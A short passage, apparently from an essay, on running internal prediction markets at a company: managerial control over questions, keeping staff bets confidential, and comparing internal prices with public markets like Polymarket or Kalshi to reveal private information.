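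Managers would still choose the questions and could close a market that embarrassed them. A publication schedule agreed in advance would make a closure more noticeable but would not prevent it. Staff might also hesitate to bet against their own project if colleagues could identify them, so the company would need to keep individual bets confidential.

Even internal prices published after a launch would help researchers. They could compare what staff believed each day with the price on Polymarket or Kalshi. If the internal price had reached 0.90 while the public price was still at 0.30, they would know that private information existed and had not reached the public market.
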